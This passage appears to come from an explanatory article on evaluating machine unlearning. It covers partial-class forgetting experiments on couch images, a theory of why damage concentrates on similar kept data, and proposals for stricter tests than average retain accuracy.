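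The average barely reflects this because 50 of the 49,550 kept images are couches. An 81-point fall in accuracy on them lowers retain accuracy by only about 0.08 points. Among the older methods, fine-tuning protected the kept couches best, but the model still recognised 60.2% of the deleted ones.

The correct forget accuracy depends on the share of the class that is deleted. The retrained network recognised 47.4% of the deleted couches when half were deleted and 17.2% when 90% were deleted, and it would recognise none if all were deleted. Whole-class removal is the only case in which the tester knows the correct value in advance and there are no kept images of the same class to damage.

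Zhao and colleagues' entanglement score doesn't capture this difference. In the ideal ten-class network, it is 1.95 for a whole class and 1.99 for half of one. The score compares the centre of the forget set with the centre of everything else, and half a class is about as far from the average kept image as the whole class is, even though the deleted half has exactly the same features as the half that stays. So a low score doesn't guarantee that removal will be harmless to every kept image.

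### Why the damage is local

Dolgova and Stich also derive the pattern in simple models. In linear regression, suppose someone applies gradient ascent to a single deleted example with features x_f. For a kept example with features x_q, the expected squared error then exceeds that of the retrained model by approximately

c · (x_q · x_f)²,

where c depends on the deleted example, the noise in the data, and the size and number of steps, but not on x_q. With features of length one, a kept example whose similarity to the deleted one is 0.9 suffers nine times as much extra error as one whose similarity is 0.3.

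For random relabelling, they study logistic regression. The random labels conflict with what a retrained model would predict for the deleted examples, and the resulting error spreads to other examples depending on how much of their features lies in the directions of the deleted ones. Training on all the kept data at the same time can, in the limit, restore agreement with the retrained model on those data, but not necessarily on new examples that share features with the deleted ones. Perfect accuracy on the kept training images therefore would not rule out damage to similar new images.

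The couch results do not show that last pattern clearly. With half the couches deleted, the network trained with random relabelling recognised 50.2% of test couches, almost the same as the retrained network's 49.6%, but it scored 11 points lower than the retrained network on the kept training couches. The theory covers linear models that fit their data perfectly, and ResNet-56 is not linear. The results better matched its prediction that damage grows with similarity. Dolgova and Stich found the largest differences from retraining among the images most similar to the deleted couches, in both the kept training data and the test data.

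Local Teacher Distillation, which follows from the theory, trains a small network only on the kept images most similar to the forgotten ones. It then uses that network's predictions for the forgotten images as training targets, in place of random labels. After half the couch images were deleted, the small network recognised 47.9% of the deleted images, close to the 47.4% recognised after full retraining. When it was trained on randomly chosen kept images instead, it recognised 0.3%. The whole procedure took less than four minutes, compared with 26 for retraining.

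It reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. In the 90% test, accuracy on the kept couches was still 23 points lower than with retraining. Dolgova and Stich repeated the 50% test with oak trees, apples, hamsters, roads and sharks, and also tested a vision transformer on photographs of house numbers. They report the same local damage, so it is not limited to couches.

### When harmful and legitimate images look alike

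People who ask for harmful material to be removed usually want to keep some similar material. A photo classifier might have separate labels for explicit images, breastfeeding, medical photographs and paintings of nudes. If it forgets the explicit class and its accuracy on breastfeeding photographs drops by 40 points, that drop lowers the average over 99 equally common kept classes by only about 0.4 points. The developer could report that the classifier had kept nearly all its accuracy, even though parents and hospitals would find it much worse.

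Retain accuracy covers only images of the kept classes, so it also misses a problem that affects even a perfectly retrained model. The model will still receive images of the forgotten class and has to give them one of its remaining labels. If the network that Khalil and colleagues retrained without trucks receives 1,000 trucks and 1,000 automobiles, about four in ten of the images it labels "automobile" will be trucks. In the same way, the photo classifier could label explicit images "breastfeeding" or "medical".

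Language models show a similar pattern of local damage. In *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark built on invented authors, a model made to forget 5% of the data did much worse on the rest of that data. Its answers about real authors also got worse, but by less. A developer removing hazardous biology would have most reason to worry about ordinary biology. A broad average could hide that loss too. If one of MMLU's 57 subjects lost 40 points and all subjects counted equally, the overall score would fall by 0.7 points.

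Average retain accuracy is therefore a poor check for this kind of request. It would be more useful to report accuracy on the kept classes most similar to the forgotten one and the largest accuracy loss in any kept class, each compared with retraining. If a request covers only part of a class, accuracy on the kept part should be reported separately, as in the couch experiments.

### What remains of the minimum test

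The evidence supports class-level forgetting as a minimum test only for methods meant to remove whole classes. After Influence Unlearning was used to remove 20 classes, the classifier still recognised 20% of the forgotten images, so the method had not fully removed those classes. But the couch experiments show that a method can be good at removing a class because it doesn't distinguish the members to remove from those to keep. Failing the test is also no reason to reject a method meant to remove scattered examples.

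A test of whether a method can forget classes needs to be harder than the usual single-class experiment. When the class was trucks, all six methods of Khalil and colleagues came within 0.04 points of retraining, so passing with ample training and good tuning rules out very little. Gradient ascent's results on other sets of intents and on 20 classes show why a method should have to pass with several classes, several seeds and more than one request size, using settings chosen in advance. The score should also include the kept classes closest to the forgotten one, where the usual average is least informative.
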